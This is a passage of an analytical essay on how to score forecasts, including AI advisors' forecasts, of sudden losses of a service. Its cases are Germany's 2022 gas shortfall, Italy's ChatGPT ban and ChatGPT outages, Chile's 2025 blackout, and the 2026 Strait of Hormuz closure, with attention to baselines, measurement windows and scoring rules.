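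Krebs also objects to judging the crisis by GDP alone. Real wages fell by 4% in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950. The cost of Germany's net energy imports nearly doubled, from 70 to 137 billion euros, and GDP doesn't fall when a country pays more for the same imports. *What if?* did report losses in national spending as well as in GDP, partly for this reason. Still, an AI advisor that correctly forecast a mild fall in output would have given German workers little idea of how much their purchasing power would fall.

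### The shock was not the one they modelled

The March forecast assumed an immediate stop in supplies and a 30% shortage of gas. Supplies instead fell gradually, Germany had five months' warning, and its gas use fell by 20%. Krebs's higher figures are also for an embargo in the spring, so the events of 2022 don't strictly test either forecast.

The mismatch is also a problem for the optimists. With their value of s = 0.1, the formula gives a loss of only 0.7% for a 20% shortfall. If the true loss was nearer 2%, the formula was too optimistic about the shock that actually happened, and the forecast looks accurate partly because that shock was milder than assumed. The loss beyond 0.7% may have come from weaker consumer spending or from something unrelated to gas.

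The model left out the usual way recessions happen. In a comment published alongside Moll and colleagues' paper, the economist James Hamilton says that holding labour and capital fixed "rules out the possibility of an economic recession by assumption". He also notes that the original paper assumed governments and central banks would support spending, which high inflation made impossible in 2022. Geerolf goes further in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo*, siding with Scholz and arguing that the models could not support such categorical statements.

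Moll and colleagues concede that leaving out these spending effects was probably the biggest gap in their work. They had rounded their highest result, 2.3%, up to 3% to allow for them. Krebs correctly objects that the 3% therefore rests on no precise calculation, but the margin turned out to be about the right size. Two later studies added the spending effects to the same gas shock, and one found losses below 3% and the other up to 3.4%.

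Much of the shock never reached German users, because Germany found other suppliers. Extra gas from Norway equalled 16% of earlier German consumption, and liquefied gas from countries such as the United States and Qatar added 13%. Hamilton calculates that Germany's pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month but its net imports fell by only about 2 billion, since it also exported less. He considers this the most important reason the damage was limited. Moll and colleagues reply, fairly, that trade is one of the ways an economy adapts. But because of that trade, the outcome is weaker evidence of how German factories would cope if the gas could not be replaced.

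#### Would an earlier stop have been worse?

Critics say Germany got through the winter only because of the Russian gas it bought between April and August. Moll and colleagues reply that Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas from April on and ended the winter with about 160 in storage. Without those imports, it would still have had about 60, or about a quarter of its storage capacity. The calculation is cautious because it assumes that the whole European Union would have stopped getting Russian gas and that Germans would not have cut their gas use any further.

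It shows that the gas would probably have lasted, but it doesn't show what the stop would have cost. Moll and colleagues accept that prices would have risen sooner or further, at a higher cost to the economy. Krebs thinks prices would have stayed above 300 euros per megawatt-hour until the winter. Moll and colleagues also estimate that weather as cold as in 2021 would have added about 61 terawatt-hours to consumption, enough to use up the whole reserve of 60 unless people had saved more.

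#### Luck and state aid

Krebs counts the mild winter as one of two main pieces of luck, and cites the institutes' estimate that milder weather explains 6 of the 17 percentage points by which gas use fell between 2021 and 2022. Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13% of the saving to the weather. The estimates use different baselines. The first compares 2022 with 2021, which was the coldest year since 2013, so almost any year would look mild in comparison. Moll and colleagues compare 2022 with the long-term warming trend, which is closer to what a forecaster in March 2022 should have expected.

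Krebs also counts weak Asian demand for gas as good luck for Germany. Moll and colleagues reply that it is hard to tell whether Asian buyers needed less gas or were put off by the high prices Europeans were paying. They also list examples of bad luck, including the French reactors, the drought and a fire that closed a large American gas export plant for eight months. On balance, they think Germany was unlucky.

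State aid is harder to separate from the result. Germany paid households the difference between the market price and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour on 80% of their past gas use. If a household used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours and its price rose from 5 to 25 cents, its bill at the same usage would rise from 500 to 2,500 euros. It would receive 8,000 × 13 cents, or 1,040 euros, even if it used less gas, so each kilowatt-hour saved would still cut its bill by 25 cents. A price cap at 12 cents would have reduced that incentive by more than half.

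*Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (Hassan, 2023) calls good policy "key", since forecasts of this kind assume that higher prices will still lead buyers to use less gas. Krebs agrees that government spending reduced the economic damage. The outcome therefore tests a forecast for a cut-off followed by large and fairly well-designed aid. Bachmann and colleagues had recommended such aid in March, so they can reasonably claim to have forecast this outcome, but a government that planned to cap prices should not have relied on their estimate.

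### Forecasters grading themselves

Moll and colleagues were open about their stake, calling one side of the debate "ours". But they chose which rivals to mention, which quarters to show and how to describe their own forecast, and most of these choices favored them. They raised the low end of their range from 0.5% to 1% and dropped the central bank's and institutes' worst cases from the comparison. Krebs was also assessing his own work. His 2022 paper called the embargo the "baseline scenario", but by 2023 he was calling it the "worst-case scenario", which made it easier to say that events had not tested it.

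The economists who discussed the retrospective at the Brookings Institution in September 2023 were more detached, though they still worked from its comparison. Hamilton judged the prediction "largely correct". Hassan checked it against evidence from outside the retrospective, the calls in which company executives answer investors' questions, using data from a firm he co-founded. At the height of the crisis, only about 2% of the risks that German companies discussed on these calls concerned gas supply, compared with nearly 8% for inflation. BASF, whose chief executive had publicly warned of ruin in March, told investors in April that it could halve its gas use without stopping production.

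An outside judge could not have recovered the missing baseline either. But in March 2022 the two sides could have agreed on which official forecast to use in its place and over which quarters to measure the gap. They could also have stated how the expected loss would change if the gas shortage turned out smaller than 30%. With all three on record, they could have settled most of the later argument over 1.9% and 4.3% by calculation.

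## Losing a service overnight: Italy's ChatGPT ban, ChatGPT outages and Chile's blackout

Germany had months of warning before its Russian gas ran out, and economists still disagree about how it would have done if the gas had kept flowing. The counterfactual is easier to estimate when a service fails overnight and soon comes back, because little else changes in a few days and a neighbour often kept the service. Researchers still have to choose which outcome to measure and for how long, and those choices can decide whether a forecast looks accurate.

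### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored their access four weeks later, on April 28. The authority's reasons were unrelated to how much code Italians were writing, so for programmers the ban was close to an exogenous shock.

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, publicly logs what each user does and when. Two teams used these logs and a difference-in-differences design to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported results while the ban was still in force. A year later, the same team replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The second team followed open-source developers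 for 16 weeks in *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Outcome | Comparison group | Window | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Chance of releasing software on a given day, among users who list an organisation | Austria and France | Monday and Tuesday before and after | Down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Chance of any productive action on a given day | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | No clear change (up 3%) |
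| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Chance of closing an issue (a logged bug or task) on a given day | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | Down about 32% |
| Bonabi and colleagues | New projects, code changes and proposed changes per week | France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban and four weeks after | Down 6.4% during the ban |

The 50% figure in the first row is much less certain than it looks. These users normally made a release on only 2.4% of days. The ban lowered that by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5, so the 95% range runs from a fall of about 9% to a fall of about 91%. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four outcomes for users with an organisation and the same four for users without one, and this was the only significant result of the eight. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance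 of at least one significant result would still have been about one in three. They found no significant fall in any outcome over the next three working days.

The 2024 version covers more than 36,000 users, up from about 8,000 in the first version, and releases are no longer among its main outcomes. The 95% range for the change in the chance of any productive action runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, which is good evidence against a large immediate drop in how many people were working. A ministry that had scored its AI advisor against the first version would have had to regrade it a year later, even though the same economists were studying the same event.

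#### Opposite answers about beginners

Kreitmeir and Raschky found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, whom they define as those with accounts from before 2017, although these developers closed fewer issues. Less experienced developers became about 8% more likely to do something productive on a given day, and project owners accepted a larger share of these developers' proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise.

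Bonabi and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Productivity fell by 15.2% among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently and didn't change significantly among the rest. They think beginners rely on ChatGPT most and have the least expertise to work without it.

An advisor could have predicted either result and given a plausible explanation for it, which is a reason to be careful with an advisor's reasoning.

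### Why the answers differ

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the window. Developers work in cycles of design, coding and testing, so a few days could miss effects that take weeks to appear. But their week-by-week estimates don't fit this explanation. Output fell most in the first week of the ban, April 1 to 7, when it was 7.9% lower than in the week before the ban, relative to the comparison group. That week includes all four days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall. In the next three weeks, output was about 3%, 1% and 7% lower.

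The choice of "before" period seems to matter more. Relative to the comparison group, Italian output was about 5% higher in the first four weeks of the study than in the four weeks just before the ban. None of the weekly differences is statistically significant, but they all go into the baseline average. Using only the four weeks before the ban as the baseline shrinks the fall from 6.4% to about 4%.

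The two teams also use different measures. Bonabi and colleagues count code changes, while Kreitmeir and Raschky record whether a developer did anything that day. If a developer makes five changes in a day instead of ten, only the first measure falls. This could explain part of the gap, although Kreitmeir and Raschky say that their results look similar when they use counts. The comparison countries differ too, and only Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users to similar users abroad. It isn't clear which of these choices reverses the result for beginners.

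#### Ways round the ban

Italians could get past the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries and estimated that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day of the ban, on a scale where 100 is a country's peak. The increase faded over the next three days, probably because people had found what they needed. Use of a hard-to-block entrance to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 9% that week.

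Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had a VPN yet. This check is weak because the search data show that people started looking for VPNs immediately.

The teams also disagree about which alternatives to ChatGPT were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky say developers could still use Claude and Bard, rival chatbots from Anthropic and Google, but Bonabi and colleagues say neither had launched in Europe. The teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages Copilot fully supports and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. The difference is well within chance error, but its direction is what one would expect if some people switched to Copilot.

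So some people in Italy still had AI help, and even ChatGPT, during the ban. An advisor could correctly forecast that a four-week ban that some people got around would do little, and that a complete loss of access would do a lot, but the Italian data can test only the first forecast.

In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that output fell because people spent time getting around the ban. If so, some of the harm might not reflect ChatGPT's value, since banning a useless but popular tool could have caused a similar fall.

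The estimates are also averages over all developers, because neither team could see who used ChatGPT. If a third of developers did (an invented figure), a 6.4% fall overall would mean a fall of about 19% among users. An advisor that correctly forecast the 19% fall among users would then seem to have overestimated the effect by a factor of three.

One headline result Bonabi and colleagues report in *Beyond Code* is that ChatGPT raises knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. That figure compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of access and shouldn't be used to check a forecast about it. The rise might be catching up after the ban, or something unrelated. During the ban, knowledge sharing fell by 2.8%, which is not statistically significant.

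#### What share prices measure

Finance researchers also used the ban to compare the share returns of Italian companies with more and less exposure to generative AI, and the more exposed companies did worse. Share prices depend on the profits that investors expect over many years, so they can fall sharply even when output hasn't changed. They also depend on guesses about how long the ban would last and whether other restrictions would follow. The returns are therefore useful for checking an advisor's forecasts of market reactions, but if the advisor forecast a fall in productivity, they mostly show whether investors agreed.

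### Scoring "a large fall in productivity"

Suppose an advisor had warned the Italian government that a ban would cause a large fall in programmers' productivity. We can't score that warning without a number, so let "large" mean 30%. A rival advisor forecasts no change. The table gives each forecast's squared error, in squared percentage points, against five possible answer keys.

| Answer key | Estimate (%) | Standard error | Forecast: down 30% | Forecast: no change |
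|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases, first two working days | −50 | 21 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Any productive action, four working days | +2.7 | 3.3 | 1,069 | 7 |
| Issues closed, four working days | −31.7 | 15 | 3 | 1,005 |
| Weekly productivity, four weeks | −6.4 | 2.1 | 557 | 41 |
| Weekly productivity, newest quarter of developers | −15.2 | – | 219 | 231 |

The pessimist wins easily on releases and issues closed, loses badly on the two broad measures of output, and nearly ties on the newest developers. If each advisor could choose which outcome to count after seeing the results, both could claim an impressive success.

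The five rows should not count equally, however. The midpoint between the forecasts is a fall of 15%. The estimates for releases and issues are only 1.7 and 1.1 standard errors from it on the pessimist's side, so chance could fairly easily have produced the pessimist's wins. The two broad measures are more than four standard errors from it on the other side. They also cover everything programmers do, which is closer to the meaning of productivity than how often they publish a release. On balance, the forecast of a 30% fall was wrong, at least for the four weeks of a ban that people could get round.

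The ban also tested ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, about four months after its launch. An advisor asked about a ban today would have good reason to forecast a bigger effect, and the 2023 estimates couldn't prove that forecast wrong.

### ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT also fails by accident, typically for hours rather than weeks. Finance researchers have found that share trading volume falls during these outages, which suggests that some investors rely on ChatGPT. Another design compares each of 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 with the same clock times on earlier days. Matching the time of day is important because activity varies over the day. Trading, for example, is heaviest near the market's open and close, so a noon outage would seem to reduce trading if researchers compared it with the whole day's average.

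A single outage is a poor test of advisors' forecasts. If the comparison for one outage has a standard error of 6 percentage points, two forecasts would have to be about 20 points apart, or 3.3 standard errors, before we could reliably tell from their scores which was right. An outage that changes trading by only a few percent therefore can't be used to tell most advisors apart.

If the chance errors in the estimates from 21 outages are independent, averaging the estimates cuts the standard error by a factor of √21, or about 4.6, to 1.3 points. Forecasts then need to be only about 4.3 points apart.

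Studying many outages also reduces the risk of mistaking a coincidence for an effect. Italy's ban began nine days before Easter, so anything unusual about how Italian programmers spent that Easter could look like an effect of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for a similar pattern before Easter 2022 and didn't find one, but some other coincidence could have affected only 2023. With 21 outages on different dates, most coincidences should cancel out. Researchers can also repeat the analysis on thousands of random sets of 21 times when ChatGPT was working, and count how often an effect as large as the one found for the outages appears by chance.

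Including more outages won't remove a bias that they all share, though. If ChatGPT tends to crash when demand is unusually high, and demand is high on days with big news, then outages will tend to happen on days when people are also trading more than usual. Comparing an outage with the same hour on a quieter day would then underestimate how much the outage reduced trading.

Researchers can also overstate how much data they have. An outage hits everyone at once, so a study that tracks 3,000 shares through 21 outages has much closer to 21 independent observations than to 63,000.

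The biggest advantage of outages for checking AI advisors is that more will happen, and future outages can't be in any current model's training data. An organiser could register each advisor's forecast now, along with the outcome to be measured and the comparison days, and score the forecasts when ChatGPT next goes down.

#### An outage isn't a permanent loss

During a two-hour ChatGPT outage, an analyst can put off reading a report until the afternoon. If ChatGPT disappeared for good, the analyst would switch to another product or do the work by hand. Postponed work makes the hourly effect of an outage larger than that of a permanent loss, because some of the missing activity happens later. The effect can also be smaller, if people can rely for two hours on work ChatGPT has already done for them. Researchers therefore can't calculate the effect of a permanent loss by multiplying the effect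 of a one-hour outage by the number of hours in a year.

People also learn from repeated failures. After several outages, a regular user might keep a second chatbot ready, so the next outage would do less harm. The average over 21 outages would then overstate the effect of the next one and understate the effect of the first.

The same problem affects research on electricity. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) points out that most economic studies of blackouts come from developing countries where firms have adapted to frequent shortages. Those studies offer limited guidance on what happens when a whole country that expects reliable power suddenly loses it.

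### Chile's blackout

Chile had such a blackout on February 25, 2025. At 3:16 p.m., a fault in the protection and control systems of a transmission line cut power to more than 90% of the population. Most customers didn't get power back until around midnight.

Gonzales and colleagues measured the damage with daily records of card payments by consumers and between businesses. Almost the whole country lost power, so they had no unexposed region for comparison. Instead, they compared the days around the blackout with the days around the last Tuesday of February in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

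Gonzales and colleagues estimate that economic activity fell by 34.4% on the day and that nearly half of the loss was recovered afterwards, according to the version accepted by *American Economic Review: Insights*. Their April 2026 working paper puts the fall at 34.7%. In that version, spending was about 4% above normal over the next four days, which recovered 16.9% of a normal day's activity and left a net loss of 17.8%.

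The fall in the payment data does not seem to be just customers switching to cash, because tax records, which include cash sales, show a similar fall of 32.6% and a net loss of 15.4%. Most card terminals in Chile are portable and have batteries that last for days. If a payment did fail for lack of power, the missing sale counts as part of the blackout's effect.

#### One day or five

Suppose one advisor had forecast that a national blackout from mid-afternoon to midnight would cut economic activity by 35%, and another had forecast 5%, but neither said over what period. If the five days would normally have been equally busy, a net loss of 17.8% of one day's activity is about 3.6% of the activity over all five.

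| Window | Estimate (%) | Squared error, forecast of −35% | Squared error, forecast of −5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 only | −34.7 | 0.1 | 882 |
| February 25 to March 1 | −3.6 | 986 | 2 |

The first advisor is almost exactly right for one window and far off for the other. Stating the loss as a share of one day's activity would remove some of the confusion, but the first advisor would still be off by a factor of two when the recovery is included.

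A shorter window would make the effect look bigger. Assuming half of a normal day's spending takes place after 3:16 p.m., the blackout cut spending in those hours by about 69%. That might be the most relevant figure for a shop deciding whether to buy a generator.

For a finance ministry, the five-day window is better than the single day, because a sale that moves from Tuesday to Thursday costs the country little. But Gonzales and colleagues counted the recovery only up to Saturday, and some people may have replaced a missed purchase the following week. A longer window would catch those sales but also more ordinary variation in spending. A rise of 1% or 2% a week later would be very hard to detect amid that variation, unlike a fall of 35% on one day.

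The window also affects which businesses seem to have suffered most. Car sales fell by 60% on the day of the blackout but later regained 52% of a normal day's sales, for a net loss of 8.5%. Supermarket sales fell by 25% and regained 9.8%, for a net loss of 15.5%. An advisor that said the blackout would hurt car dealers more than supermarkets would be right if we counted only Tuesday's sales, but wrong over the whole week. One would expect this, because people can put off buying a car for a few days, but they don't make up for a missed meal by eating twice as much the next day.

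#### From $36 million to $984 million

The spread is even wider for forecasts in dollars. Gonzales and colleagues put the lost card transactions at about $70 million on the day, or $36 million after the recovery. *Estudio encargado por Enel revela que el costo total del histórico apagón* (Peña, 2026) reports that a study commissioned by the power company Enel put the total cost of the same blackout at about $984 million, between 14 and 27 times as much.

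Both figures could be reasonable answers to different questions. Card payments miss factory output, spoiled food, danger and inconvenience, so Gonzales and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound. It probably isn't a strict one, because a shop that fails to sell a shirt still has the shirt, and the lost sale therefore overstates the shop's loss. An advisor that forecast a cost of "hundreds of millions of dollars" would be wrong by one figure and fairly accurate by the other, so the ministry would have to decide what it means by cost before asking.

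#### Where the power stayed off longest

Gonzales and colleagues also estimated how much more activity fell in places that lost more electricity. In a simple comparison of Chile's communes, its smallest administrative areas, each extra percentage point of lost electricity went with an additional fall in activity of only about 0.1%, which could easily have been due to chance.

The simple comparison is probably misleading. If grid operators restore power first where a blackout does the most damage, the places that wait longest are the ones it harms least. Gonzales and colleagues therefore used two instrumental variables that affected how soon the power returned but probably had little to do with local business. One was the distance from the original fault, since operators started restoring power far from it. The other was how quickly the province's power plants could restart.

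With these, the estimate rose to 1.9%, with a standard error of 0.6. An advisor that had forecast 1.5% would look about 15 standard errors off in the simple comparison but less than one off in the better one. The 1.9% can hold only for modest differences between places, because at that rate losing an extra 60 points of electricity would cut activity by more than 100%. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that neither instrument is perfectly random.

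#### A forecast made three days later

Nathan Pincheira, chief economist at the investment firm Fynsa, published a forecast on February 28, 2025, well before these estimates existed. In Fynsa's *In the shadows* (2025), he predicted that the blackout would take between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points off February's annual growth in economic activity. He started from the usual effect of losing a working day, about 0.5 points, and widened it to between 0.2 and 0.8 because the blackout might hit some sectors and spare others. He then halved the range because the power failed in mid-afternoon.

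The card data aren't enough to tell whether Pincheira was right. A net loss of 17.8% of a day is about 0.6% of a 28-day month, which is above the top of the range, but the forecast was for the whole economy. As Pincheira noted, many mines and other continuous operations have their own generators, and most students were still on holiday. February's official growth figure wouldn't be enough either, because Pincheira had expected growth of 0.3% without the blackout, and an ordinary error in that number could easily exceed the 0.25 points at the middle of the range.

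Pincheira had some relevant experience. When storms caused blackouts in 2024, Fynsa greatly overestimated the economic effect, probably because of the same backup generators and the hours at which the power failed.

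## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war, has lasted for most of 2026. That has given researchers plenty of time to question AI models about it, whereas a blackout is usually over before anyone can finish a forecast. The models in one early test had finished training before the war began, so they couldn't have memorised the outcome. But the test scored only their predictions of events, not how well they understood what the closure caused.

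### Closed, reopened and half closed again

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran warned commercial ships to stay out of the Strait of Hormuz. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) reports that recorded transits fell by 96% between February and March, to fewer than three ships a day. The United States and Iran announced a ceasefire on April 7, but the strait stayed closed, and within a week the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports.

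On June 14 the two governments announced an agreement, and some traffic returned. According to the Chicago Fed, a branch of the US central bank, oil had mostly cost between $90 and $110 a barrel before the agreement, and by late June it was back near its pre-war price. The truce collapsed in early July. On July 14 the US military said it had restored its blockade because Iran was attacking commercial ships, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. military restores blockade in response to Iran's attacks on ships* (2026).

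Reports since then seem to contradict one another because they count different things. Many tankers now cross with their transponders, which broadcast a ship's position, switched off, as Tan (2026) described in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*. In mid-October, the data company Kpler put oil flows through the strait at 82% of the pre-war level. On December 3, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) put visible crossings at about eight ships a day, down from 138 before the war. The same site published an estimate that 10 to 12 million barrels of oil a day were still getting through, which is at least half the pre-war flow. If an organiser had asked in the summer whether the strait would be open in December, the same forecast could now count as right or wrong, depending on which measure was used.

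### Forty-two questions about eight days

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a small version of Gemini 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They chose 11 moments between February 27, the day before the bombing, and March 6, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which events they remembered most vividly.

At each moment, the team gave every model the same file of news articles published since February 1. The number of articles grew from 158 at the first moment to 1,787 at the last, which was too many to fit, so the team dropped the oldest. In each prompt, the team asked the model to analyse the situation, answer one question and give a probability. The 42 questions included whether Iran would retaliate and whether Britain would join the war. Two researchers read every answer and recorded the probability.

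The team then checked whether each event had happened by the time of writing, at least a week later. The score is one minus the average gap between the model's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.80 if it happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.50.

| Questions about | Average score | Best model | Worst model |
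|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, gas and shipping | 0.79 | Gemini, 0.88 | GPT-5.4, 0.69 |
| The outbreak of war | 0.74 | Gemini, 0.78 | GPT-5.4, 0.62 |
| The spread of the war | 0.67 | Qwen, 0.74 | Gemini, 0.63 |
| Politics and leadership | 0.67 | Gemini, 0.78 | GPT-5.4, 0.55 |
| All 42 | 0.72 | Gemini and Qwen, 0.75 | GPT-5.4, 0.63 |

The models scored highest, at 0.85, on questions set just after Qatar stopped producing gas, such as whether gas prices would rise and whether importers would look for other suppliers. They scored lowest, at 0.55, on questions about whether the war would spread further, asked when nine countries were involved. On the single question of whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, the average score was only 0.18. The models had apparently put the chance at about 82% on average, but Iran had not withdrawn by the team's cutoff.

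Li and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable at tracing economic consequences than at reading political intentions. That may be true, but the economic questions also look easier. One was whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. Someone who answered 90% to all four Qatar questions would have scored 0.90 if all four events happened, as they seem to have. That would have matched or beaten every model except Qwen, which scored 0.91.

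The scoring rule also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.70. Scoring by squared error removes this incentive. GPT-5.4 may have come last partly because its forecasts were cautious. It gave Iranian retaliation an 80% chance where Claude gave 95%, and Iran did retaliate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bolder models can look better under their rule, and they advise against using the scores to rank models.

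Some of the questions were also hard to grade fairly. One was whether the United States could deploy ground forces "if the conflict escalates further". The average score on it was 0.38, apparently because the United States had not deployed any. But a model could reasonably give a high probability to a deployment after further escalation and a low probability to the escalation itself.

The study also shows signs of leakage. In an answer dated February 28, Claude wrote that Mojtaba Khamenei had become Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on March 3. Claude had finished training by then, so the information probably came from the news file, perhaps from an article that a newspaper later updated.

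Even with that help, Claude put the chance of a full closure of the strait at only 20% to 35%. GPT-5.4 also rated a full closure as less likely than limited disruption, because a closure would hurt Iran's own economy. The strait was effectively closed within days. These misjudgements didn't affect the scores, because they appeared in answers to a question about retaliation.

The team also saved the models' answers to broader questions that it didn't score, including how the war might end. By March 6, the models mostly predicted a fragile pause in the fighting within four to eight weeks, and the ceasefire came in just under five.

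### Predicting an event and predicting an effect

An advisor who had given oil a 90% chance of passing $120 a barrel by the end of April would score well, because the price reached about $126 on April 30.

Two advisors could both give that answer and still disagree about the cause. One might attribute $50 of the price of a barrel to the closure, while the other attributes only $15 to it and the rest of the increase to bombed oil facilities and fear of a wider war (the figures are invented). They would get the same score but give very different advice to a government that wants cheaper fuel and is deciding whether to send its navy to escort tankers.

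An advisor can also estimate the closure's effect correctly and still forecast the wrong price. If it correctly thought the closure would add $50 to the price of oil but expected a glut that never came, its forecast would have been too low.

Some of the study's questions use causal language, such as "Could these attacks lead to significant volatility in global oil prices?" But the researchers only needed to check whether prices became volatile to grade that question. A causal version might be "By how many dollars a barrel did the closure raise the average price of Brent crude from March to May 2026, compared with a war in which ships kept sailing?" The last clause is needed because a spring with no war is a different counterfactual.

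That question would be hard to settle. Oil costs roughly the same everywhere, so no country can serve as the unexposed group. Economists could use the jump in price when the war began (about 50% by March 6, according to the Chicago Fed). But the bombing and the closure started almost together, and fears of war were already moving oil prices in February. The fall in price in June is no easier to interpret, because the agreement that partly reopened the strait was also meant to end the war.

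A more promising question is, "How much more did the closure reduce industrial output from March to June 2026 in countries that got most of their oil and gas from the Gulf than in countries that got little?" Economists could use difference-in-differences to answer it if they had each country's monthly output and its energy imports in 2025, before buyers switched suppliers.

Comparing countries that depend on Gulf oil with countries that don't would measure only the extra harm to the dependent ones. Every country that buys oil paid the higher price, and the comparison cancels out the harm both groups shared. It also assumes that nothing else affected the groups differently that spring. South Korea gets most of its crude oil from the Gulf, but it is also a major producer of memory chips for AI data centres, and a boom in chip exports could hide much of the damage. Economists could leave out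 electronics, or compare industries that use a lot of energy with others in the same country.

Researchers could still put this question to the five models that Li and colleagues tested, as long as the models have no access to later news. GPT-6 Astra would have an advantage because its training data run until the end of April.

### Estimates of the damage

Economists have published many estimates of what the closure would cost, but most come from models of the economy rather than from natural experiments.

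Veetil and Vemmarath traced how shortages would spread through 4,350 combinations of country and industry. They assumed that 90% of the sea trade through the strait stopped and that prices stayed fixed. They stress that their estimated losses aren't forecasts, because the estimates leave out emergency reserves, pipelines that bypass the strait, and the substitution that higher prices would encourage.

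*Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models* (Golden, Indelicato and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to an AI advisor. A language model writes scenarios, chooses the assumptions with human analysts, runs existing economic models and summarises the results, but it is not allowed to supply any results of its own. The team ran 16 economic models on five scenarios, which differed in how long the strait stayed closed and how far the fighting spread.

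*How Times Have Changed*, by Kilian, Plante and Richter of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models the United States and the rest of the world separately. The table also includes projections from the Dallas Fed as reported by EUCI, an energy training company, and by Axios in *Why the Iran oil shock hasn't walloped U.S. growth* (2026).

| Source | Assumed disruption | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
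| Veetil and Vemmarath | Near-total closure, no bypass or reserves | World output −2.8%, South Korea about −10% |
| Golden and colleagues, two trade models | Quick reopening, wider fighting | World output −0.8% to −0.9% |
| Dallas Fed, in EUCI | Two-quarter closure | US output −0.1%, rest of world −0.2% |
| Dallas Fed, in EUCI | Three-quarter closure | US output −0.3%, rest of world −0.8% |
| Dallas Fed, in Axios | The 2026 disruption | US growth −0.3 points, rest of world −1.7 points |

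The two reports of the Dallas Fed's estimates agree on the United States but differ by a factor of two on the rest of the world, probably because they measure the loss differently. EUCI's figures cover four quarters. Anyone scoring an advisor against "the Dallas Fed estimate" would first have to decide which report's figures to use.

The Dallas model nearly matched the average US oil price from March to May, according to AOGR's *Conflict demonstrates the value of strong domestic energy production*. That is some reason to trust the model's account of the oil market, but it doesn't test the model's estimate of lost output. If an AI advisor agreed with that estimate, the agreement wouldn't show that the advisor was right about output.

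The United States would plausibly suffer less than most countries. The Boston Fed's *Reassessing the U.S. Economy's Vulnerability to Oil Shocks* shows that net imports covered about two-fifths of the country's oil use in the 1970s, and that it was a net exporter by 2019. *From Importer to Exporter* (Känzig, Stock and Zanotti, 2026) also examines that change.

#### Do Gulf producers gain or lose?

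The models differ even on whether the closure helps or hurts Gulf oil producers. In Golden and colleagues' two trade models, Gulf producers gain about 2.5% to 2.7% of GDP if the strait reopens quickly, and more than 3% in one of the models if it stays closed for long. In Veetil and Vemmarath's model, the exporters behind the strait lose more than 10%.

The likely reason is that the trade models treat the closure mainly as a rise in the oil price, which benefits sellers. Veetil and Vemmarath hold prices fixed and assume that shipping stops, so sellers can't deliver. Their account is more convincing for countries like Qatar, which halted gas production within days. Saudi Arabia can send some of its oil through a pipeline to the Red Sea and sell it at the higher price, so it may have done better.

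A rough guess at how the Gulf economies would have done in peacetime should be enough to settle this dispute, because the forecasts are more than 12 points apart. Most of the disputes over Germany's lost gas require a more precise baseline. Economists should use output adjusted for inflation, because a country that sells half as much oil at twice the price has the same revenue but has produced much less.

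### Why the outcome was milder than feared

On October 8, Martin Wolf's column in The Irish Times, *How much longer can the world absorb the Iran war shock?* (2026), called the disruption to oil supply, prices and the world economy "surprisingly manageable so far". This compares the disruption with what people had feared, so it doesn't establish how the world economy would have performed with the strait open.

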